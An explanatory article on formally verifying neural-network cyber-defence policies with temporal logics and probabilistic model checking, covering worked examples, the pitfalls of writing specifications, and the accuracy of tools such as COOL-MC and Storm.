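# Verifying temporal-logic properties of neural network policies in security: what the guarantee covers and where it stops

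## What is checked when a policy is formally verified

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to decide whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Researchers first applied it to computer hardware and conventional programs, and now apply it to policies as well. A policy, written π, is the function that chooses an agent's action from what the agent observes. The policies discussed here are neural networks, usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts the network to increase that reward. A policy that defends a computer network might observe alerts and choose whether to watch a machine more closely, disconnect it or reinstall its software.

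The case for formally verifying a learned policy is that a policy proven to have a property deserves more trust than one that has only passed tests. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) summarizes this claim in the section heading "Verify, to Trust". A test examines one input or one run, and nobody can try every run of a system that has billions of them. A proof covers every run, and if the property fails, the attempt at proof can produce a counterexample, a specific run that violates it. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) adds a reason specific to learned policies. A policy's actions affect which situations it faces next, so errors that look harmless at each step can compound over a long run, and the resulting failures may be too rare for testing to find.

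### Learned defenders in late 2026

"Security" here covers defending computer networks, responding to intrusions once they have begun, and protecting physical infrastructure such as power grids. Autonomous cyber defence is the use of software agents that choose responses to intrusions without a person approving each one. A 2023 report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and its counterpart at the Alan Turing Institute in London found no agreed definition of the term, and used it for agents that take over some of human defenders' tasks and react "at the speed of digital attacks".

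The defender that Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained in *FOE-Dreamer*, for example, guards eight machines. Every five seconds it receives, for each machine, the number of new alerts, whether the machine is up, whether a trap has fired and a few similar signals. It then either isolates a machine, reboots it, increases its logging, plants a decoy or waits. It never sees directly whether an attacker controls a machine, and an administrator's routine health check can look exactly like an attacker's scan. *Smart Grid Security* (2024) applies a verification procedure to the neural network of a defender for an electricity grid.

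All of this is still research, so a verification result in this field is, for now, evidence about a candidate for deployment. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, a November 2026 audit of a benchmark for learned defenders, Rice, Park and Kwasinski say they know of no defender in production that learned its response policy by reinforcement learning. Companies automate their responses with playbooks, which are fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known signature appears. The evidence for learned defence comes almost entirely from simulators and small testbeds. The subtitle of *FOE-Dreamer* mentions "operational networks", but Du and Kiekintveld make clear that this means an emulated company network with no real attackers or users. Governments want to go further. According to *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025), British, American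 and Canadian defence bodies formalised a collaboration on AI and cybersecurity in 2024, and the stated goal of the British-led research it builds on is fully autonomous defence.

### A defender with two actions

Suppose a network has one workstation and one critical server. At any time, the attacker is outside the network, on the workstation, or on the server. The attacker starts outside. At each step, the defender either monitors, which changes nothing, or restores the workstation by wiping and reinstalling it. An alert sounds whenever the attacker is on the workstation and at no other time. Real defenders don't have alerts this reliable. The probabilities below are invented.

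| Attacker's position now | Defender's action | Attacker's position next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside | Monitor | Workstation 0.1, outside 0.9 |
| Outside | Restore | Outside 1 |
| Workstation | Monitor | Server 0.3, workstation 0.7 |
| Workstation | Restore | Outside 0.995, server 0.005 |
| Server | Either | Server 1 |

This table is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so how the attacker got onto the workstation makes no difference. The MDP is the environment model, written M, and represents the network, its users and the attacker.

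The table leaves open which action the defender takes, and the policy settles that. Let π monitor when there is no alert and restore when there is one. Two rows of the table then drop out, restoring while the attacker is outside and monitoring while the attacker is on the workstation, and no choices remain. What is left is the induced Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state by probability alone. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, a paper about a tool that builds such chains from trained networks, writes the step as

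Tr(s, s′) = Tr(s, π(O(s)), s′)

where Tr gives the probability of a transition and O(s) is what the agent observes in state s. In words: in each state, look up what the agent would see, ask the policy for its action, and keep only the probabilities that belong to that action. It makes no difference to this step whether π is a one-line rule or a large neural network, since the tool only needs the network's answer in each state that the policy can actually reach.

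### Three requirements as formulas

A property, written φ, is a requirement in a form that a program can check. Requirements about behaviour over time need a temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U). The basic facts in a formula are labels that the modeller attaches to states. In the example, *breached* marks the state with the attacker on the server, *alert* the state with the attacker on the workstation, *handled* any state in which the policy orders a restore, and *evicted* the state with the attacker back outside. With ¬ for "not" and → for "implies", three typical security requirements become:

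- "A critical server is never breached": G ¬breached
- "Every alert is eventually handled": G (alert → F handled)
- "The attacker is evicted before reaching the server with probability at least 0.99": P≥0.99 (¬breached U evicted)

The formulas for the breach and for the alerts belong to linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced for checking programs in 1977. An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, which is an infinite sequence of states, and a system satisfies the formula when every possible run does. The eviction formula belongs to probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can bound the probability that runs behave in a given way. Such a bound is written as P followed by a comparison, a threshold and a condition on runs.

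A model checker is a program that decides whether a model satisfies a formula. Given the induced chain of the example, it would reject G ¬breached and return the run outside, workstation, server as a counterexample. This run has a probability of only 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005, but the formula must hold on every run. The alert formula holds because the policy orders a restore whenever an alert sounds. It holds even on runs where the restore comes too late, since it requires only that the restore follow the alert, not that it work. The checker evaluates the eviction formula from the state with the attacker on the workstation. The probability of eviction from there is 0.995, so this formula also holds.

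So the same policy in the same model violates "never breached" and satisfies "evicted with probability at least 0.99". These results are consistent because the eviction bound applies to each intrusion separately, not to the life of the network. The probability that the server has been breached by the hundredth intrusion is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

G ¬breached is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A run that violates it does so at a definite moment, and nothing later can undo the violation. The alert formula is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. No finite part of a run can refute a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen later. The alert formula therefore sets no deadline, and a defender that handles each alert after a year satisfies it. The "until" in the eviction formula combines both kinds,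 because it requires that no breach happens before the eviction and that the eviction eventually happens.

A model checker can also compute a probability instead of comparing it with a threshold. Gross trained a policy to schedule repairs for three bridges under a shared budget and found a 3.5% probability that the policy would let the bridge network become unsafe within 20 years, compared with 0% for the best possible policy. Such a figure is exact for the model but is not a forecast about any real bridge, and Gross warns that the model's deterioration rates are artificial.

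### The three parts of a result

Every result of this sort has the form *M under π satisfies φ*, written M, π ⊨ φ. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) gives the general version for any AI system. The verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no, typically with a counterexample when the result is no. Marzari and colleagues list the set of starting states as a separate input, whereas in the example the starting state is part of M.

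Each part limits what the result covers:

- **The model.** Lower the chance that a restore succeeds from 0.995 to 0.98 and the eviction formula fails, although nobody has touched the policy.
- **The policy as analysed.** This is one network with one set of weights. In the definition that Gross uses, it also keeps no memory and always gives the same action for the same observation. Retrain the network, or let it pick its actions at random from a distribution, and the result no longer applies.
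- **The formula.** As the 39% shows, a proof of one requirement can say little about another that sounds similar.

Some published work calls a policy "verified" without using an environment model. *Smart Grid Security* took a set I of possible inputs to the defender's network, computed the range of outputs the network can produce from them, and checked that this range does not overlap a set U of unsafe outputs. Marzari and colleagues call such checks step-wise verification because they concern single decisions. Step-wise verification is the more mature branch of the field and has better tools, but it includes no next state, so by itself it cannot establish "never breached" or "eventually handled". Those requirements need closed-loop verification, which analyses the policy and the environment model together over many steps. Because "verified" can refer to either kind, a reader needs to know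 which was done.

### Testing, verification and validation

Testing means running the policy and watching what happens. In the example, each intrusion has a 0.5% chance of ending in a breach, so a tester who stages 200 intrusions has a 37% chance of seeing no breach and might well conclude that breaches are impossible. The model checker finds the breach at once. However, a tester can run the real software on a real or emulated network, while the proof applies only to M.

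Validation means checking whether M and φ are the right model and property. Suppose another policy for the same network restores the workstation at every step, whether or not there is an alert. In the model, this keeps the attacker out forever, so the policy satisfies all three formulas. It also makes the workstation useless, since the machine is always being reinstalled. The proof is correct, but nobody specified that people need to use the workstation, and a model checker cannot detect a missing requirement.

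The model needs the same scrutiny. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), a medical study that used the same tool as Gross, worked with a model that sorts intensive-care patients into roughly 700 states, and it cautions that policies verified there may not transfer directly to real clinics. More generally, Wing points out that a verifier has to assume that the descriptions of the environment and the property are correct, and the proof cannot show that they are. Wing suggests checking the description by some other means, such as statistics, or starting from one small enough for a person to inspect.

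### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust differs from trustworthiness, and the claim that proof earns trust conflates them. An operator trusts a defender when willing to let it act, whereas a defender is trustworthy if it in fact does what the people relying on it need. An operator may trust a bad defender because its dashboard looks reassuring, or refuse to trust a good one.

In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) describe an agent that scores each proposed response to an intrusion between 0 and 1 and refers the decision to a person when the score is low. They present the score as a measure of "system-internal decision reliability rather than subjective human trust". A verification result is likewise evidence of the system's trustworthiness, but it leaves open how much a person should trust the defender as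 a result.

A proof of G ¬breached is also evidence about only part of trustworthiness. Wing lists reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability among the properties of a trustworthy computing system, adds others such as fairness and accountability for AI, and notes that some of them may never have a formal definition. The experts CSET interviewed about cyber defence wanted, among other things, agents that a human operator can redirect or shut down, that log their decisions for later review, and that an adversary cannot steal or compromise. The proof does not show that an agent meets any of these requirements.

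## Writing a security requirement as a checkable property

A security team usually starts with a sentence such as "the defender throws intruders out before they reach the critical server", which someone must translate into a formal property φ. Seshia and colleagues describe this as a well-known difficulty even in fields where formal verification has succeeded, and a worse one for systems that learn. The translation requires five decisions: which events to name, whether they describe the true state of the network or only what the defender observes, how much time the defender has, what probability is acceptable, and from which states the property must hold.

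### From a sentence to a formula

Each event in the sentence needs a label on the states of the model. "Reaching" the server could mean that the attacker can contact it, can log in to it, or has copied data from it, and each meaning gives a different property. If the model has no variable for copied data, no formula can mention data theft. Labels for results are safer than labels for actions. In the example of the workstation and the server, *evicted* is safer than *handled* because a restore can come too late.

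Labels should also be small, because a model checker cannot analyze the logic within a label. *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) follows the principle that a translation should reveal as much logical structure as the language allows. "Neither breached nor offline" should become ¬breached ∧ ¬offline, with ∧ for "and", rather than a single label such as *fine*.

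When alerts are less reliable than in the example, the true state and the observation need separate labels. Here *compromised* marks the attacker's presence on the workstation, and *alert* marks what the defender sees. A property about *alert* tests whether the policy follows its procedure, while one about *compromised* tests the policy together with its sensors, which is closer to what the security team wants to know. Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the whole system's behaviour in this way, since a formal requirement for the learned component alone may be impossible to write. Checking both properties helps to locate a fault. If the policy handles every alert but not every compromise, the sensors are missing some compromises.

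PCTL expresses deadlines with the bounded operators U≤n (until) and F≤n (eventually), which require a condition to be met within n steps. Since n counts steps of the model, whoever writes the property has to know how long a step lasts. For a defender that acts every five seconds, like the one in *FOE-Dreamer*, an hour is 720 steps. Some security rules depend on past events, such as "isolate a machine only if an alert has sounded for it". LTL has past-time operators for these rules. They make some formulas shorter but, as Danso and colleagues note, add nothing to what the logic can express.

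Requiring an event on every run is often too strict. Suppose a restart works nine times out of ten and the defender keeps trying. The LTL formula F online is false, because on one possible run every attempt fails. That run has probability zero, so the PCTL formula P≥1 (F online) holds, and it is the better translation of "the machine comes back".

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, say that thresholds below 1 can look arbitrary, but engineers often derive them from component failure rates and a broader case for what is acceptable in a given use. Whoever writes the requirement must also decide what unit the probability applies to, such as one intrusion or one year. If an organisation expects 100 independent intrusions a year and accepts a 1% annual chance of any breach, each intrusion may succeed with a probability of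 at most 1 − 0.99^(1/100), or about 0.0001. The eviction formula then needs a threshold of about 0.9999 rather than 0.99.

No policy for the example network can meet that threshold, since even an immediate restore evicts the attacker with probability 0.995. A model checker can compute from M the highest probability that any policy can achieve, before anyone trains one. Gross (2026) writes this maximum as Pmax in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*. If Pmax is below the threshold, the organisation has to change the network or accept more risk.

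The starting state can ruin an otherwise good formula. Model checkers normally evaluate a formula from the initial state, and in the example the attacker starts outside. But *evicted* marks exactly that state, so ¬breached U evicted is true immediately, for any policy. The bound has to apply from the moment of compromise, which PCTL can express by placing one probability bound inside another:

P≥1 (G (compromised → P≥0.99 (¬breached U≤12 evicted)))

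The property holds if, with probability 1, whenever the attacker is on the workstation, the defender has at least a 99% chance of evicting the attacker within 12 steps and before any breach. This covers every compromised state reachable from the initial state under the policy. If operators might switch the defender on mid-incident, the author has to add the possible states at that point as initial states.

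### Formulas that a useless defender satisfies

A correct proof of a poor formula can make a useless defender look safe. In the table, *online* marks states in which people can use the machines, and *offline* marks all others. A repaired formula replaces the original, whereas a companion property is a separate check meant to expose the original's fault.

| First attempt | Useless defender that satisfies it | Repaired formula | Companion property |
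| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Never breached": G ¬breached | Disconnects every host for good | G (¬breached ∧ F≤720 online) | Availability: G F online |
| "Every alert is handled": G (alert → F handled) | Does nothing while a silent attacker moves in | G (compromised → F≤12 handled) | Reachable trigger: P>0 (F alert) |
| "Eventually restored": G (offline → F online) | Reconnects hosts after a year | G (offline → F≤720 online) | Time bound: the probability of F≤720 online, computed from each offline state |

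The companion in the first row, G F online, requires that the machines come back online again and again, and the disconnecting defender fails it. But a defender that reconnects them for five seconds every hour satisfies both the companion and the repaired formula. A stricter companion would require the machines to be online, say, 95% of the time in the long run. LTL and basic PCTL cannot express this long-run average, but many probabilistic model checkers can compute it.

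The alert formula, G (alert → F handled), fails in a less obvious way. Suppose the attacker in the example evades detection, so no alert ever sounds. The policy then monitors forever, and the attacker is certain to reach the server, after about 13 steps on average. The formula is still true on every run, because an implication is true whenever its first half is false. This is called vacuous satisfaction, which means that the property holds only because the situation it describes never arises.

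The companion property P>0 (F alert) tests whether an alert is possible under this policy. If it fails, one can compute Pmax for F alert on M, without fixing a policy. A result of zero means that alerts cannot occur in the model, so the proof is worthless. A positive result means that alerts can occur but this policy prevents them, which may be good or, as with the policy that constantly reinstalls the workstation, bad. Passing the test is not enough, because it passes even if only one intrusion in ten sets off an alert. Only the repaired formula, which replaces *alert* with *compromised*, covers the other nine.

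*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) measured how often checks pass without testing anything of substance. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were each asked to write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent and distributed systems, from 100 English descriptions. Of the 300 results, 30 passed the model checker, but only 12 of those passes were meaningful. Of the other 18, nine described a system that never left its initial state, and nine passed only a check that variables held the right type of value, which rules out nothing about the system's behaviour.

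An until-formula avoids some of these problems because it requires progress as well as safety. Gross gives two requirements for a robot. The probability of a collision must be at most 0.01, and the probability of reaching the goal without a collision on the way must be at least 0.99, written P≥0.99 (¬collision U goal). A robot that never moves would usually meet the first requirement but cannot meet the second.

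### Why a reward does not replace a property

In reinforcement learning, the designer uses a reward to express what the defender should do. The reward adds everything up into one number, so even if breaches carry a large penalty, a policy can make up for more of them by causing less disruption.

Suppose the defender can answer an intrusion in two ways. A quick restore costs users 1 unit of disruption and lets the attacker through with probability 0.02. A full isolation costs 5 units and lets the attacker through with probability 0.005. If the designer sets the penalty for a breach at K units, the expected rewards are:

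- quick restore: −(1 + 0.02K)
- full isolation: −(5 + 0.005K)

Isolation scores higher only when K is above 4/0.015, or about 267. With K = 100, the quick restore scores −3 and isolation scores −5.5, so a perfectly trained policy chooses the quick restore and evicts only 98% of intruders. Whatever the penalties are, this policy violates the property that requires eviction before a breach with probability at least 0.99.

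A designer could raise K, which works in this example, but the right value depends on the other penalties. If the penalty for disruption doubles, K has to exceed 533. To find out whether K is large enough, the designer has to compute the probability of a breach, which amounts to checking the property. Makarova and Abbas also cite results showing that no single numerical reward can capture certain common goals.

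Near-optimal policies also need to be checked, because a few wrong actions in certain states can break a requirement. Gross had language models write the weights of small policy networks without training, then correct them against a dataset of optimal actions. In one of six runs on a requirement about fuel reserves, this correction raised the policy's agreement with the dataset to 98.4% but broke the requirement. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the language model revised the policy so that it met the requirement again.

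A property does not rank the policies that satisfy it, so Makarova and Abbas combine it with a reward. Their algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy a PCTL formula, although it may stop at a local optimum. They describe a home care robot whose reward encourages it to finish its tasks quickly, while separate norms govern matters such as the order of shower, breakfast and medication. For a network defender, the reward could cover disruption and cost, and the formula could set the limit on breaches.

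### Requirements that LTL and PCTL cannot express

The choice of logic also determines which requirements can be written. LTL cannot express "the operator can always regain control", because LTL describes what happens on each run and this requirement is about what remains possible. PCTL can express it as P≥1 (G P>0 (F shutdown)), which means that from every state that arises, there is some chance of reaching a shutdown.

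Confidentiality is harder to write as a checkable property. One form of it, non-interference, requires that secret information not affect what an outsider can observe. Suppose a defender has a confidential list of the machines that hold payroll data and responds faster to alerts on those machines. An attacker who sets off alerts everywhere and times the responses can work out the list. The leak can't be detected from a single run, because a fast response is unremarkable in itself. Detecting it requires comparing two runs that differ only in the list.

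No LTL formula can express non-interference. Suppose one system has only one possible run, in which a machine is on the list and the response is fast, and another has only one possible run, in which the machine is not on the list and the response is slow. Neither system leaks, because an observer of either one can only ever see one run. A formula for non-interference would therefore have to be true of both runs. But then it would also be true of a system that can produce either run, and that system does leak. PCTL does not help, because each of its probability bounds applies to a condition on single runs.

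Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined the term *hyperproperties* for requirements on sets of runs. Logics such as HyperLTL can express many of them by adding quantifiers over runs, as in "for all runs r₁ and r₂, if the attacker acts the same way in both, the attacker sees the same responses in both".

An ordinary model checker can sometimes check non-interference through self-composition. The verifier builds a model with two copies of the network, each controlled by the same policy and facing the same attacker, but with different secrets. Non-interference then becomes the safety property G same_response. The combined model can be much larger than the original, with up to 490,000 pairs of states for a model with 700 states. In a probabilistic model, the two copies may respond differently by chance, so the check has to compare the probabilities of responses rather than individual runs.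 *HypRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train policies for hyperproperties, but the trained policies still need checking.

Other requirements have no agreed events to define them. "The defender acts proportionately" might mean that it never isolates a hospital's server over a single weak alert, that no milder action would have worked, or that the disruption costs less than the expected damage. Seshia and colleagues argue similarly that nobody can write down mathematically what software that recognises people in images is supposed to do. A team can choose a substitute such as G (isolate_server → two_alerts), which allows the defender to isolate the server only while two alerts are active. A model checker can verify that rule, but people still have to judge whether following it amounts to acting proportionately.

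### How often people and language models get formulas wrong

Even when a requirement fits the logic, people often write the wrong formula. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate English sentences into LTL. The students got 47% of their answers wrong, and the participating researchers, all of whom had seen LTL before, got 28% wrong. The most common error was a missing "always". In the running example, dropping the G from G(alert → F handled) leaves a formula that covers only an alert at the first moment. No alert sounds at that moment, so every policy satisfies the formula.

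*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports the same confusion in a larger group, based on 2,261 answers from about 254 users of an online tutor. Although the questions were multiple choice, 23% of the answers were wrong. In 29% of the wrong answers, the user had assumed an "always" that was not in the formula. Most users were learning the logic, so the error rate for experienced verifiers may be lower.

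Language models make similar mistakes. Danso and colleagues tested seven of them, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula. On average, only 24% of the translations were correct. Asking the models to build the formula as Python code helped a lot, and the best combination of model and prompt reached 72%. The most common error was a temporal operator that covered too much or too little of the sentence.

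The researchers also gave Claude 4.5 a set of 56 security requirements, such as when a login session expires. Between 38% and 59% of its formulas were correct when the researchers supplied the events, and between 40% and 47% when the model had to find them itself. These percentages exclude formulas that the checker could not compare with the reference. Judging by the reported fractions, more than a third of the 56 were excluded. The remaining cases are too few to conclude that security requirements are harder than others, and with events supplied, the model did better on security requirements than on general sentences in two of the three prompting styles.

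A translation can have the correct temporal structure but refer to the wrong events. *GinSign* (2025) tested NL2TL, an earlier translation system, on commands for traffic lights, search and rescue, and a warehouse. NL2TL got the structure right for 95% to 99% of sentences, but only 46% to 60% were right once each event also had to match one in the target system. Sentences in academic benchmarks also tend to be easy. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) notes that they are typically short and contain words like "always" that correspond directly to an operator.

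The models in these tests are now old. Current ones very likely do better, but it is unclear how much better they do on real security requirements. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey from August 2026, found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks, although more than 90% of generated LTL formulas were grammatically valid. A model checker accepts any grammatical formula, so it gives no warning when the meaning is wrong.

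A successful proof does not reveal an error in the specification either. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a human review of 300 benchmark problems that pair programs with formal specifications. Nine of the 14 specification errors were found only in that review, after the wrong statement had already been proved. Human review also has limits. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports that participants needed more time to detect incorrect conditions, often accepted plausible ones quickly, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. Both studies concern conditions on ordinary programs, which are easier to read than nested temporal formulas.

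Reviewers can check a formula more easily when they have something concrete to look at. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes using the language model to explain how each part of the formula corresponds to the original sentence, and discusses a tool that draws a formula as a timeline. The person writing the requirement can also test the formula on defenders with known faults, such as one that does nothing, one that disconnects everything and one that responds a day late. If any of these defenders satisfies the formula and those accompanying it, the writer has found a mistake before relying on a proof.

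## Computing the answer exactly on a small model

When the model is small, a computer can go through every state the policy can reach and calculate the probability that a property holds. The tool COOL-MC does this for neural network policies. The user supplies an MDP, a trained policy and a PCTL formula. COOL-MC builds the induced Markov chain and passes it to Storm, an open-source model checker, which computes the probability. Gross and three co-authors published COOL-MC in 2022, and the bridge and sepsis studies of 2026 both used it.

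### Building the chain

COOL-MC reads models written in PRISM, a language that describes a system through variables and commands. The following model has a single host and, once again, invented probabilities:

```
mdp
module host
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 clean, 1 foothold, 2 breached
  [monitor] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=0) + 0.1:(s'=1);
  [restore] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=0) + 0.1:(s'=1);
  [monitor] s=1 -> 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.5:(s'=2);
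  [restore] s=1 -> 0.9:(s'=0) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [monitor] s=2 -> 1:(s'=2);
  [restore] s=2 -> 1:(s'=2);
endmodule
label "breached" = s=2;
```

Each command gives an action, the condition under which it is available, and the possible next states with their probabilities. On a clean host, the attacker gains a foothold with probability 0.1 per step, whatever the defender does. If the defender restores a host with a foothold, the host becomes clean with probability 0.9 and is breached otherwise. If the defender only monitors the foothold, the attacker breaches the host with probability 0.5 per step, and a breached host stays breached.

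Suppose a trained network monitors when the host is clean and restores it when there is a foothold. COOL-MC then builds the chain like this:

1. It starts in the initial state, clean, feeds that state to the network and gets the action "monitor".
2. It looks up where monitoring a clean host can lead. The answer is clean with probability 0.9 and foothold with probability 0.1. It records both transitions. Foothold is a new state.
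3. It feeds foothold to the network and gets "restore", which leads to clean with probability 0.9 and to breached with probability 0.1. Breached is a new state.
4. Breached leads only to itself. No new state is left, so the chain is complete.

The chain has three states and five transitions. COOL-MC never used the command for monitoring a foothold, because this policy never takes that action. Leaving out unused actions saves little here, but it can save a lot. In the earlier example with the workstation and the server, the policy that restores at every step keeps the attacker outside forever, so its chain has only one of the three states.

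COOL-MC also stops exploring wherever the property is already decided. For instance, once the host is breached, the defender's later actions can't change whether a breach occurred. The size of the chain therefore depends on the formula as well as the policy. In the bridge study, Gross needed 27,856 states to compute the probability that a bridge fails, but only 5,174 for the probability that a bridge falls into poor condition, which happens sooner.

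When the network picks an action that is not available in the current state, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. The result therefore applies to the network together with this rule.

### From the chain to a probability

Most security queries ask for the probability of reaching a set B of target states, such as the breached ones. Let xₖ(s) be the probability of reaching B from state s within k steps. Then:

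- xₖ(s) = 1 if s is in B
- x₀(s) = 0 if s is not in B
- xₖ(s) = Σ Tr(s, s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′) if s is not in B and k ≥ 1, with the sum over all next states s′

The probability of a breach within ten steps is the average probability of a breach within nine steps, taken over the possible next states. The model checker starts at k = 0 steps and works up.

Without a time limit, the k disappears and each state gets one equation:

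- x(s) = 1 if s is in B
- x(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to B
- x(s) = Σ Tr(s, s′) · x(s′) otherwise

The line for states that cannot reach B is necessary because a harmless state that leads only to itself would otherwise produce the equation x = x, which every number satisfies. The model checker finds these states by following the transitions backwards from B and taking the states it doesn't reach.

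The only change for an until-formula such as ¬breached U evicted is that *evicted* marks the target states and every breached state gets the value 0. To find the highest probability any policy could achieve, the model checker works on the MDP instead of the chain. In each state, it computes the sum for every available action and takes the maximum. The resulting equations are called Bellman equations, and their solution is the Pmax of the previous section. Taking the minimum instead gives the lowest achievable probability, Pmin.

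### The example worked out

Write c(k) for the probability of a breach within k steps from clean and f(k) for the same probability from foothold. The equations become

c(k) = 0.9 c(k−1) + 0.1 f(k−1)

f(k) = 0.1 + 0.9 c(k−1)

with c(0) = f(0) = 0. The 0.1 in the equation for f is the chance that the restore fails at once.

| Steps k | c(k), from clean | f(k), from foothold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
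| 2 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.165 |
| 13 | 0.105 | 0.187 |
| 100 | 0.598 | 0.635 |
| 1,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

A breach from the clean state takes at least two steps, one to gain a foothold and one for the restore to fail, so c(2) is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. After ten steps the probability is about 0.080, so the policy satisfies P≤0.1 (F≤10 breached). It would violate the same bound if the limit were 13 steps.

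Without a time limit, the equations are c = 0.9c + 0.1f and f = 0.1 + 0.9c. The equation for c simplifies to c = f. Putting this into the equation for f gives c = 0.1 + 0.9c, so c = 1, and a breach is certain.

The two answers describe the same defender. Each foothold has a 10% chance of becoming a breach, and a successful restore only sends the attacker back to the start. The attacker usually gains at most one foothold in ten steps, but with no time limit can keep trying until one becomes a breach. On average, this takes ten footholds, each requiring ten steps to gain and one to deal with, so the breach comes after 110 steps. If a step lasted five seconds, as it does for the defender in *FOE-Dreamer*, the probability of a breach within an hour would be about 99.9%.

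Better training would not lower these probabilities, because Pmin, the minimum over all policies, is also 0.080 within ten steps and 1 without a limit. Whoever wrote the requirement has to either choose a time limit that matters in practice, such as the time until a human analyst takes over, or change the network so that restores fail less often.

The same effect appears in a larger model from March 2026. Gross trained a policy to order platelets for a blood bank, where stock expires within five days, and found a 2.9% probability of running out within 200 steps (100 days, at two steps per day). As the time limit increased from 150 to 400 steps, the probability rose by about 11% of its value, on average, for every 25 steps added, so the 2.9% figure applies only to the 200-step limit.

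More detailed questions need only a different formula. Gross also computed how often the blood bank runs out without its stock first dropping below five units, a drop that would have warned the staff. The answer was 1.5%, about half of all the cases in which the blood bank runs out. A network defender could similarly use ¬alert U breached to compute how likely a breach is before any alert has sounded.

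### What "exact" means, and how simulation differs

The numbers in the table are calculated from the chain without sampling, and researchers usually call such results exact. On large models, however, there is a small numerical error. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that linear programming, a standard optimization method, can give exact fractions, but model checkers usually use value iteration, which approximates. It computes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, as in the bounded case, and stops when two successive rounds differ by less than a chosen tolerance. According to *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), this was the default in Storm.

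A small difference between rounds does not guarantee that the answer is close. In the example, value iteration with a tolerance of 0.000001 would stop after about 990 rounds, when c is still 0.0001 below the true value of 1, an error a hundred times the tolerance. Model checkers usually avoid this error for probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which they identify beforehand from the structure of the chain, but it can still affect probabilities in between.

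The tolerance also affects the answer. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, computed the best chance of winning a children's board game, a model with about 22,500 states. With Storm's default tolerance of 0.000001 the answer was 0.631, and with a tolerance of 0.1 it was 0.582. Newer methods compute a lower and an upper bound and stop only when the two are close, which makes the result sound. Soundness is worth insisting on when the threshold is extreme. The eviction threshold of 0.9999 from the previous section is only 0.0001 below 1, so an error of that size could change the verdict.

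Simulation instead estimates the probability by playing out many runs of the policy in the model and counting how many end in a breach. It is called statistical model checking when the result comes with a stated level of confidence. In the example, the true probability is 0.080, but someone who simulates 100 runs of ten steps has an 18% chance of seeing more than ten breaches and wrongly concluding that the policy violates the bound of 0.1. Getting within 0.001 of the true value with 95% confidence takes about 280,000 runs.

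Properties without a time limit are harder still to estimate, because each simulation run has to stop at some point. With runs of 100 steps, the estimate would be close to 0.60, although the true answer is 1. The stated confidence may also be wrong. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the available tools and found that many use statistical methods that are wrong more often than the stated confidence allows. But simulation does not have to store every reachable state, so it still works when the chain is too big to build.

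### Any network that gives one answer per state

COOL-MC uses only the network's action in each reachable state and never examines the weights, so a bigger network only makes each query slower. Many step-wise tools analyse the weights, so they need more computation as the number of layers and neurons grows. The bridge policy had four hidden layers of 512 neurons, or roughly 800,000 weights, and COOL-MC built and checked its chain in 51 seconds.

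*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) used language models as policies. A program turned each state into a prompt, sent it to the model, and extracted an action from the reply. One task was to cross a slippery four-by-four grid to a goal without falling into the water. Four of five small open models fell in with probabilities between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

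The fifth, a version of Mistral, had the lowest probability, 0, but it can never reach the goal, because its chain contained only four states and the goal is six moves from the start. It avoids the water by staying near the start, much like the defender that prevents breaches by disconnecting everything.

The main drawback was the language models' slow replies. Checking one of these models took more than four hours on a chain of 17 states, while checking the conventionally trained policy took less than a second.

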